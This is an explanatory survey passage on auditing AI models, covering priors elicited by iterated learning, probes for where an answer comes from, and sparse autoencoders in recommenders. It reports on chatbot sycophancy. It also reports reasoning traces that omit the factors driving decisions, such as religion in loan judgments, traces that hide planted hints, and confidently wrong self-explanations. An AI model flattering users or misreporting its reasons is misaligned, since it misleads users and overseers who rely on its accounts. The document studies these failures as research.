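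Chen and colleagues call the interventional credit *true to the model* because it depends on the formula and gives no credit to an unused input. Calculating it, though, requires scoring viewers who don't exist, such as one with 3 for A and 1 for B. They call the observational credit *true to the data* because it reflects the fact that A and B always go together, but it can't distinguish the three formulas. When inputs are independent, the two credits are the same.

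The same effect appears in health records from 25,535 people. A model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't one of the inputs, but the observational version assigned it credit because it correlates with some of them.

Whether the interventional or observational ranking is better depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which makes it more useful to a rejected applicant who needs to know what would lower the model's prediction. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40, at least when the underlying model used only a few genes from each correlated group. That ranking is more useful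 to a biologist, who wants to know which genes affect the response rather than which correlated genes one model happens to use.

An auditor therefore has to decide what the audit should find out before choosing the method. If a company promises to stop using the family score, the interventional credit shows whether that would change anything, and with the formula 2A it wouldn't. If the company says it has already removed a sensitive characteristic such as ethnicity, the interventional credit for that characteristic will be zero, and the audit may miss another input that stands in for it. The observational credit can reveal that connection, though Chen and colleagues note that checking which inputs correlate with the characteristic can do so too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both credits for prediction tasks based on US census data, which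 seems safer when an auditor can do both.

When a fact appears both in a supplied document and in a language model's weights, the document supports the model's answer, but deleting the document may not change that answer. An auditor can check whether a medical chatbot's advice agrees with the current guideline by comparing the two. To find out whether the advice will change when the guideline does, she can edit the guideline and ask again.

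## Getting a language model to reveal its assumptions

Unlike a guideline, a prior isn't written text that an auditor can edit. Asking the question without the evidence doesn't reliably reveal the prior, since the tests with missing images showed that the answer then depends on how the prompt describes what is missing. Researchers have also tried inferring the prior from a pattern of answers and asking the model what it assumes.

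### Inferring a prior from a chain of answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If it answered 78, a program drew a new age at random between 1 and 78, say 31, and asked the same question about a man of that age. Each answer set the range for the next random age. The first few answers depend on the starting age, but after enough rounds the distribution of answers should match the model's prior for men's lifespans.

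A smaller example shows why. Suppose a model assumes that 80% of viewers prefer drama and 20% prefer comedy, and that everyone picks their favourite genre three times out of four. The experimenter starts with a comedy fan, draws a film that viewer might have watched, shows the model only that film, and asks which genre the viewer prefers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the viewer prefers drama is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 if the film was a drama and 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 if it was a comedy. The model must answer by *sampling* from these probabilities, so after a comedy it answers "drama" 57% of the time. The experimenter then draws a film for the type of viewer the model named and asks again.

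| Probability that the answer is "drama" | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a comedy fan | 0 | 0.659 | 0.775 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Starting from a drama fan | 1 | 0.835 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.800 |

Both rows approach 0.8, the prior, although nobody told the experimenter that number. In general, let $h$ be the model's answer, $d$ the data drawn from it, and $h'$ the next answer. If $h$ already follows the prior, then

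$$\sum_h p(h)\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h'\mid d)=\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d)=p(h'),$$

so the next answer follows the prior too, and the chain has nowhere further to go. This is a form of *Gibbs sampling*, a standard way to draw from the joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn given the other.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. Psychologists had already given most of these tasks to people. In one, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how often a gene switched on in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 that weren't, then asked it to estimate the strength of the protein and of the background causes. Within seven or eight rounds, the chains settled on a prior that looked much like the human one. Zhu and Griffiths compared the two by eye because the human results were available only as published figures.

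Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the prior they recovered from 100 chains could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about proteins and genes. Its predictions correlated modestly better with the answers than those from a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. The correlations were 0.86 for the recovered prior and 0.85 for the flat prior when the protein switched the gene on, and 0.79 and 0.72 when it switched the gene off, though in the second case the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

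For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The clearest difference was in the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. The researchers also used chains to get dates for speculative events that models tend not to forecast when asked directly. The median for a Mars colony was 2050, but there were no human chains to compare it with.

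The strangest result came from a test in which GPT-4 saw the outcome of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its prediction then set the odds for the next 10 flips. Over repeated rounds, the predictions drifted toward 0 or 100 heads, as if GPT-4 assumed that most coins nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails.

### When the chain settles on something else

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the coins. If a model has no prior about coins and just scales up the flips it is given, it turns 7 heads in 10 flips into 70 in 100. The next 10 flips then come from a coin with a 70% chance of heads and might give 8 heads, or 6. The count changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because the coin now always lands the same way.

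Scaling up doesn't change the expected number of heads from one round to the next, so the starting point determines what share of the chains end at each extreme. If they all start at 3 heads in 10, then 30% will end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The procedure produces this split, which looks like a strong belief in biased coins. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior".

Cui and Yu tested six models by starting the chains from different values. If a model samples from its posterior, its chains should end with the same distribution wherever they start. GPT-4o mini failed on coins, and its results closely followed the formula for scaling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, and their chains settled around 50% heads, a much more sensible assumption about coins. All six models passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so they have shown only that its result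 for coins could be an artefact.

The check can expose a false prior, but passing it doesn't prove that the prior is true. In the film example, a model that always gives the most likely answer would say "drama" after either film, since both probabilities are above one half. Its chains would reach 100% drama from every starting point and pass the check, though the prior is 80%. Something like this happened with GPT-4o, which avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains always ended at all heads. Cui and Yu accept that this doesn't reflect a belief about coins. A more direct check is to ask one question many times and see whether the answers vary as much as they should under the posterior.

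The chain method, which psychologists call *iterated learning*, has a second weakness. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how people read facial expressions, points out that the experimenter has to choose a rule for generating the data, and the responder may assume a different one. If the model in the film example believed that viewers pick their favourite genre nine times out of ten, but the experimenter drew films from that genre only three times out of four, the chain would settle at 71% drama instead of 80%.

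Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid the chain. They write questions that contain no evidence for any answer and read the probabilities the model gives to each option. In one test, they gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. Every shift from 0 to 25 was equally plausible, but all three models strongly preferred some shifts. Gemma 3 4B put most weight on a single shift, perhaps because the classic Caesar cipher shifts letters by 3. When the prompts contain no evidence, the paper's elaborate mathematics amounts to averaging the log-odds over many questions, with a slight pull towards equal probabilities.

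The same researchers applied this to a set of questions about social stereotypes whose correct answer is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on the usual single-number measure of bias, but for different reasons. On religion it mostly answered "unknown" and put most of the remaining probability on the stereotyped answer. On disability it seldom answered "unknown", and it guessed both with and against the stereotype. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. So far it also requires questions that give no evidence for any answer, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

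The contradictions that Filbry and colleagues found between conversations suggested that a model may not use the prior it states. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) measured the difference between a model's stated prior and the working prior behind its predictions. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a mean and a margin of uncertainty for how strongly each of several measurements should predict a disease. They then had it make predictions for invented patients and inferred the weights it was using. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference), the stated and working priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical datasets. The working weights often clustered near zero, so the model seems to have stated medical knowledge that it did not use in its predictions.

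### Asking the model what it assumes about the user

The second route is to ask the model what it assumes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied why chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. The researchers suspected that the models assume users want reassurance when those users may want information.

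Verbalized Assumptions prompts come in two kinds. In the open-ended kind, the model must list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a description and a probability, before it replies. In one example, a man admitted to parking in supermarket spaces reserved for pregnant women and asked whether he was in the wrong. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusive parking, 0.3 to a wish to have his behaviour justified, and 0.2 to rebellion against social norms.

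In the scored prompts, the model gives numbers from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. Four concern whether the user wants validation, is in the right, knows more about the situation than the model, and wants an objective view. The other five are kinds of support: emotional, companionship, belonging, information and practical help. The scores for a woman whose boyfriend had deleted all his photos of her included 0.85 for emotional support, 0.8 for validation and 0.7 for information.

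The researchers ran the open-ended prompt on 500 messages from each of six datasets, using six models. On the three datasets of personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of outputs on average. For posts asking strangers whether the writer behaved badly, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions about personal dilemmas and 2% of those about ordinary chatbot requests, where creative writing was the main theme. These figures show that the assumption is common but don't establish that it is wrong, since some people who ask strangers whether they behaved badly surely do want validation.

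To test how plausible the assumptions were, the researchers had models list ten for each of 90 messages, then asked people to choose the best of the first, fifth and tenth. People picked the first assumption more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The average accuracy rating was 4.3 out of 5 for GPT-4o's assumptions and 3.7 for Gemini's and Llama-3.3 70B's. These ratings are biased upward because each person rated only the assumption they had just picked as the best.

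For the three strongest models, the scored assumptions were moderately good at separating messages that people had labelled high on a dimension from those labelled low. The AUC was about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Asking a chatbot what it assumes about a user may also change how it answers the user's other questions. When a model had to score its assumptions before replying, the reply was sometimes more sycophantic than usual.

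### From stated assumptions to behaviour

A model might produce a plausible list of assumptions unrelated to how it writes its replies. To look for a connection, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues trained 63 probes, small classifiers that each predicted one of the nine scores from the internal activity of Llama-3.3 70B or Llama-3.1 8B as it processed a message. The probes on the larger model distinguished high scores from low ones with an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.85.

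This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of the probes predicted scores from GPT-4o or Gemini, and they did nearly as well as the probes that predicted Llama's own scores. Llama's activity can't contain Gemini's assumptions, but it does contain a good deal of information about the message, and a probe can use that information to predict what any capable reader would say about its writer.

Steering, which adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, is a better test. The researchers had a second language model rate the steered replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Raising "seeking emotional support" made replies more emotionally validating with all seven probes for that dimension, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Raising "seeking information and guidance" made replies less validating. Contrary to prediction, raising "seeking an objective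 view" made replies more hedged and indirect, which counts as a form of sycophancy on this scale.

The largest drop in an automatic quality score was about 10% when the researchers steered through assumptions, compared with more than 50% when they steered with probes trained on sycophancy itself. But steering through assumptions had only small effects on whether models corrected factual errors or false beliefs about cancer, which is unsurprising if the models lack the knowledge to correct them.

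If the stated assumption and the steered direction were the same thing, steering should change both what the model states and how it replies. The most telling result, reported in an appendix, is that steering moved the stated score as expected for only 17 of 27 probes on the larger model and 15 of 36 on the smaller one. Something along these directions influences the replies, but the model's stated assumption reflects it only part of the time. The researchers caution that the directions may capture related features of language instead of an assumption about the user.

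They also asked why models would assume that people want validation. In a survey, one group read questions and judged what kind of support the asker was seeking. Another group imagined putting the same questions to an AI system and said what they would expect.

| | Emotional support or reassurance, from people | Emotional support or reassurance, from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions worded to invite reassurance | 94% | 58% |
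| Posts asking "was I in the wrong?" | 68% | 54% |

The rest expected objective information or advice. The researchers conclude that models trained on conversations between people carry over an assumption that suits people better than machines.

The gap is probably real, but the two groups answered different questions. One was about what an asker seeks and the other about what someone expects from a machine, and a person may want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get any. A follow-up with more closely matched wording, on 90 messages of all kinds, again found that people expected more information and practical help from AI. Even in the first survey, more than half expected reassurance from AI on these questions, so a model that always assumed users didn't expect it would also be wrong about many of them. The study didn't vary the training data, so the explanation based on human conversation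 remains a conjecture.

### Whether a model's account can be trusted

Suppose a chatbot suggests a baked dish for dinner and, when asked for its assumptions, lists that the user has an oven. The recipe does need an oven, but that assumption may not have caused the choice. The user can check by saying that she has no oven, or that she does, and seeing whether the recipe changes. A model's list of assumptions can leave out some that affect its answer and include others that don't.

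Many current models write out their reasoning in a *reasoning trace* before they answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these traces mention the factors that change decisions. Seven models judged job applications, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 cases per task. Another language model read 30 cases from each task and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, a program made two versions of each case that differed only in that attribute. The program flagged an attribute if changing it shifted decisions significantly but it appeared as a reason in the traces for no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

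Every model had at least one such attribute. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, usually without citing either attribute. In loans, both Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3 to 4 percentage points. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 points. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model through its instructions, their program found 85% of them.

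The study's main example is Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version's trace and acceptable in the other's. The study sampled only one response per version, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. The reported effect and its p-value imply roughly 350 flips in 2,500 pairs, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion explains only about 90 of the 350. A model that cited religion whenever religion changed the decision would then have cited it in about 26% of flips, which is below the 30% threshold. Claude's 12.4% is well below 26%, so the omission is probably real but smaller than that figure alone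 suggests.

Citing a factor doesn't prove candour either. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok 4.1 Fast the most transparent model, and it mentioned one racial attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary traces, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But they count a factor as cited even when the trace dismisses it as irrelevant, so a trace that wrongly denied the influence of an applicant's background would still count as citing it.

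Other researchers plant a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B, and check whether the model's trace discloses that it used the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left such hints out of their traces, with disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that tested only one kind of hint and found that three reasoning models disclosed it much more often than ordinary models did.

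Part of the disagreement comes from how much the model needs its trace to reach an answer. A model may be able to pick B directly from the hint, without using the steps it writes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore separates two requirements: the trace should be enough to determine the answer, and the model should need the trace to get there. A trace can meet the first requirement and fail the second. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model can't solve the problem without them. That gives more reason to trust a trace on a hard calculation than on a hiring decision, which a model can make in one step.

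Self-explanations contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict its decisions in similar cases. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

That doesn't require the model to have any special insight into its own workings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this by collecting odd behaviours from real conversations and editing the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

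The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had simply read the same conversation. In a further test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both its own behaviour and the other's. In every comparison, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. A model with private access to its own reasons should have predicted itself better than the other model could.

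Training models to give explanations in their own words worked less well. The explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong. As a result, the explanations misled strong readers, although they helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues caught the errors because they had edited the prompts and checked whether the answers changed. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them $1 to $2, so there is little reason to rely on a model's explanation alone when editing the prompt can test it.

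## Reading assumptions from a model's internal activity

Editing a prompt shows what an answer depends on, but someone has to guess the right edit and run the model again. Anyone with the model's weights can instead record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can then look for a pattern that indicates whether the answer was read from a document or recalled from training, or whether a recommendation was based on a viewer's tastes or on popularity.

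### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers.

Suppose a researcher has several thousand answers and knows whether each came from stored knowledge ($y=1$) or from the context ($y=0$). She records the activations $h$ at one layer and one position in each answer. The probe computes

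$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise $-\sum\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$, which penalises confident mistakes most. The language model itself doesn't change. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and $b=-0.3$, the sum is 0.8, so the probe puts the probability of stored knowledge at 0.69.

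If the probe labels new answers correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the model may not use that information, as shown by the Llama probes that predicted Gemini's assumptions. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the label. If every answer from stored knowledge were about a famous person and every answer from a document were about an obscure one, a probe that detected fame would score 100%. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the text alone, or by testing the probe on cases where fame doesn't predict the source.

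### Document or stored knowledge

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) labelled the source of each answer by giving models false information that conflicted with their earlier answers. They asked four small models for facts, then asked again with a false statement before each question, for example that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan. If the model repeated the false statement, they labelled the source as context. If it kept its earlier answer, they labelled the source as stored knowledge. They discarded all other answers.

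They trained the probes on some kinds of fact, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as employment. From the middle layers onward, a probe that read the last word of the relation in the question ("is a citizen of") was right about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. As a control, they probed the first word of the prompt, which the model processes before the false information appears. Those probes did no better than chance for most of the models.

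A probe would be more useful where the document and the model's memory agree, but these probes had no such cases to learn from.

Boer and colleagues built AttriWiki, a dataset that avoids conflicts. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so the model had to read it. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

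Their main probe blends the layers, $\bar h=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell$, and learns how much weight $\alpha_\ell$ to give each one. Most of the weight went to the upper-middle layers. Classifiers that read only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68 out of 1, so the wording gave away some of the labels. The probe did much better, at least on the easier tests:

| Test | Source the model should have used | Probe's result |
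|---|---|---|
| New AttriWiki passages | Either | 91–92% correct |
| SQuAD questions, each with a passage that answers it | Context | 94–99.7% correct |
| WebQuestions, with no passage | Stored knowledge | 97–99.9% correct |
| Known fact, unrelated passage | Stored knowledge | 92% correct |
| Unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer's words | Stored knowledge | 72% correct |
| Known fact, passage that also states it | Unknown | 87.1% labelled context |

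These results come from the first word of the answer. At the end of the name, the score on AttriWiki reached 0.96.

The probe transferred well to SQuAD and WebQuestions, but a probe that merely detected a passage would have scored 100% on both, because every SQuAD question came with a passage and no WebQuestions question did. The test with unrelated passages rules out that explanation. However, the probe's accuracy fell to 72% when the answer's words appeared in the passage by coincidence, so it seems to respond partly to whether the answer is somewhere in the prompt.

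This weakens the 87.1% figure, the one an auditor would most want. When a passage repeats a fact the model already knows, the prompt always contains the answer's words, and nobody has an independent label to check the probe against.

The model also made more errors when it relied on the wrong source. Using an irrelevant passage when it needed stored knowledge raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and using stored knowledge when it needed the passage raised it by about 30%. A warning from the probe would therefore be useful, but each model needs its own probe, and the method works poorly on answers that don't centre on a name.

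### Probing for mirages

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, asked whether activations also show when a model answers a question about an image without relying on the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they ran each question with and without its image and labelled the response from the comparison:

- It is "mirage-like" if both runs give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
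- It is "non-mirage-like" if the run without the image expresses uncertainty or states that the question needs an image.
- It is "ambiguous", and left out, if the model answers confidently without the image but the two answers differ.

The label is a rough proxy, since matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image. The "non-mirage-like" label depends entirely on the run without the image, so a probe that reads only the run with the image has to predict what the model would do without it.

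Topic and style could also reveal the label, since some subjects produce more mirages than others. To limit this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times. If one wording led to a mirage-like response and another didn't, they kept one of each as a training pair, so that the image and the meaning of the question were the same in both. A simple classifier that used only the words was right 45 to 67% of the time on these pairs, compared with 68 to 82% on the full set.

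The results below are for probes trained on the pairs from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Chance is 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Probe on the run with the image | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
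| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The last column is based on runs with and without the image, not on two wordings of a question. For each response, the researchers subtracted the activations without the image from the activations with it, $\Delta h=h^{\text{img}}-h^{\varnothing}$, and trained a probe on the difference. But the label also comes from comparing these two runs. If the model says it can't see an image in one run and describes a fracture in the other, its activations will differ. The probe may therefore reach much of its 97% by recovering the rule that produced the labels.

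The most accurate probe is nearly redundant for checking a single live answer, because a hospital's system would have to run the question again without the image to use it, and could then compare the two answers directly. The probe might help with ambiguous cases, where the answers differ, but the researchers had no labels for those.

The probe that needs only one run is too inaccurate to use as an alarm. Suppose it is right 72% of the time on both kinds of response, and 100 of 1,000 answers are mirage-like. It will correctly flag 72 of those and wrongly flag 252 of the other 900, so only 22% of its warnings will be correct. On two of the six rows, it beat the words-only classifier by 3 points or less, with test sets of at most 100 responses. Probes on individual attention components reached 81%, but the researchers chose the best component by its score on the test data, which inflates the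 figure.

### Textual bias and spurious images

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In a *textual bias*, the model answers from the wording of the question alone. In a *spurious image*, it internally represents visual content that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. If they are right, removing questions with revealing text from a benchmark would address textual biases but not spurious images.

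They base this mainly on differences between benchmarks. Mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little text. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like questions there needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text $Q$ alone helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid \text{"What is the answer?"}).$$

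For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text helped on the first two and hurt on the third.

This is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple choice, and listing the options probably makes the model more likely to give the correct one, regardless of what it has learned. Training separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't should have improved accuracy if the two kinds of mirage corresponded to different patterns of activity, but accuracy stayed at 58 to 61%. The researchers also found no mirage signal in the parts of the model that process images before the language layers. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and say that testing it will require changing the activations.

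### Changing the activity

If a component carries information from a document, disabling it should stop the model using the document. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, tried this with *attention heads*, components that each pass information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They estimated each head's contribution $R_h$ to an answer in two situations, and took the difference between the averages:

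$$D_h=\mathbb{E}\left[R_h(\text{false answer, read from a passage})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[R_h(\text{true answer, no passage})\right].$$

The 100 heads with the highest scores are the *in-context heads* and the 100 with the lowest are the *parametric heads*. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in all. Disabling 20 heads of the relevant kind cut its performance by 14 to 64%, depending on the test, and disabling 100 cut it by 44 to 69%. Disabling random heads made almost no difference. Disabling heads identified on one set of questions had the same effect on another set.

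The two groups of heads only partly separate use of the document from use of memory. Disabling parametric heads had little effect on answers from passages, but disabling in-context heads also damaged answers given without a passage. Some in-context heads process the question itself. Activity in an in-context head is therefore not enough to show that the answer came from a document.

Other in-context heads, which the researchers call *retrieval heads*, copy words. When the researchers hid the title of a poem in a biography and made these heads attend to it, Llama reproduced the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% when they used random heads. A probe on the retrieval heads of three models separated copied answers from remembered ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, and located the copied word in the passage 84 to 97% of the time. This probe has better support than most because the researchers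 had shown what the heads do before probing them. But they trained it on false passages, so it too is untested where the passage and the model's memory agree.

The most thorough study of images is *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), which used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The study counted a picture only if the model gave the expected answer without the image. It measured the *margin*, the model's score for the answer in the image minus its score for the expected answer. Across eleven open models with eight different designs, the answer in the image scored higher 64 to 82% of the time.

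To find where the image's evidence reaches the answer, the researchers ran each of eleven models on the original picture and replaced some of its activations with those from a greyscale copy, which carries less evidence. In the early layers, the replacement affected the answer only at the positions that hold the image, while in the late layers it did so mostly at the position where the model produces its answer. The crossover came between 53 and 74% of the way through the network in every model.

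They then used half the pictures to pick the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the image's answer, and tested those heads on the other half. In seven of the eight designs, replacing the heads' output with its average value reversed 4 to 25% of the image's wins, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads. So the heads help the image win, but most of its wins remained without them. In the eighth design, Gemma 3, this way of choosing heads didn't work.

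Strengthening the heads threefold recovered only 12 to 33% of the cases in which the expected answer had won over the image. If the image already wins 75% of the time, recovering a third of the remaining cases would add about 8 points, minus any existing wins the change reverses. On a second set of pictures, the chosen heads beat random ones in only five of nine models, and the change reversed more of the image's existing wins than the researchers had set as acceptable.

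Sharpening or enlarging the surprising object didn't help either. But when the whole picture was badly blurred, restoring just that object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that when the picture is clear, the evidence already reaches the answer but the model's expectation outweighs it.

They also found that the evidence follows the same path through the network when the image agrees with the model's expectation. A monitor therefore can't detect an override by looking for a separate circuit. It can instead compare the scores of the two candidate answers partway through the network. This comparison predicted which answer would win with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.83 on the three LLaVA models, but someone must supply both "eagle" and "parrot" in advance.

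### Splitting a recommender's numbers into features

A recommender's activations are harder to label than a language model's, because nobody knows which recommendations came from the user's taste. Researchers have mostly used *sparse autoencoders*, which look for structure without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse one represents the input as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand.

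Let $x$ be the list of numbers with which the recommender represents a user. One common version computes

$$z=W_{\text{enc}}^\top(x-b),\qquad a=\text{Top}_K(z),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b.$$

The first step scores every feature, the second keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the third rebuilds the list from the remaining scores. Training minimises the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a term that encourages unused features to become active again. Another version keeps all positive scores but penalises their total, minimising $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$.

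Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, used the penalty on a film recommender and measured how much sparsity reduced ranking quality. They replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and used NDCG@10 to check how well it still ranked each user's next film. NDCG@10 works like the NDCG@5 above but counts the top ten.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average number of active features | NDCG@10 |
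|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.041 |

They chose 0.1, where the features matched genres best, but at that setting the "sparse" description uses more numbers than the 64 in the original list. A version with nine features is short enough for a person to read, but it loses 13% of the model's ranking accuracy.

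Some features have recognisable meanings, even though the model was given no genre labels. The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, and the best for science fiction had a correlation of 0.64. The figures were only about 0.3 for drama and crime, and animation and children's films shared one feature.

### Finding and adjusting popularity

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for popularity bias. They published a fuller version of the method, PopSteer, as *From Insight to Intervention* (2026), which works as follows:

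1. Train the recommender and the autoencoder on real users.
2. Invent one group of users who chose only from the most popular 10% of items and another who chose only from the least popular 10%.
3. Compare how strongly each feature $j$ responds to the two groups, using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages in units of their spread:
$$d_j=\frac{\mu_{j,\text{pop}}-\mu_{j,\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\text{pop}}^2+\sigma_{j,\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}.$$
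4. For real users, lower the features with a large positive $d_j$ and raise those with a large negative one, by $w_j\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's usual spread and $w_j=\alpha\,|d_j|/\max_i|d_i|$.
5. Rebuild the user's numbers and rank the items again.

If a feature averages 2.0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, then $d_j=3$. If the largest $d_j$ of any feature is 6 and $\alpha=2$, the method lowers this feature by one standard deviation.

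The 2025 version, which differs in small details, gives exact figures for the drawback. The Gini index measures how unevenly the system recommends items, where 0 means it recommends every item equally often.

| Dataset and change | NDCG@10 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, unchanged | 0.1166 | 0.749 |
| MovieLens, half the features adjusted | 0.1167 | 0.732 |
| MovieLens, all features adjusted | 0.1106 | 0.668 |
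| MovieLens, random noise in all features | 0.1110 | 0.739 |
| Last.fm, unchanged | 0.6247 | 0.586 |
| Last.fm, all features adjusted | 0.6036 | 0.483 |
| Last.fm, random noise in all features | 0.6015 | 0.588 |

Adjusting all the features reduced ranking accuracy by about 5% on MovieLens and 3% on Last.fm. Adding random noise reduced accuracy by about as much but barely changed the Gini index, so the features influence how often the model recommends popular items.

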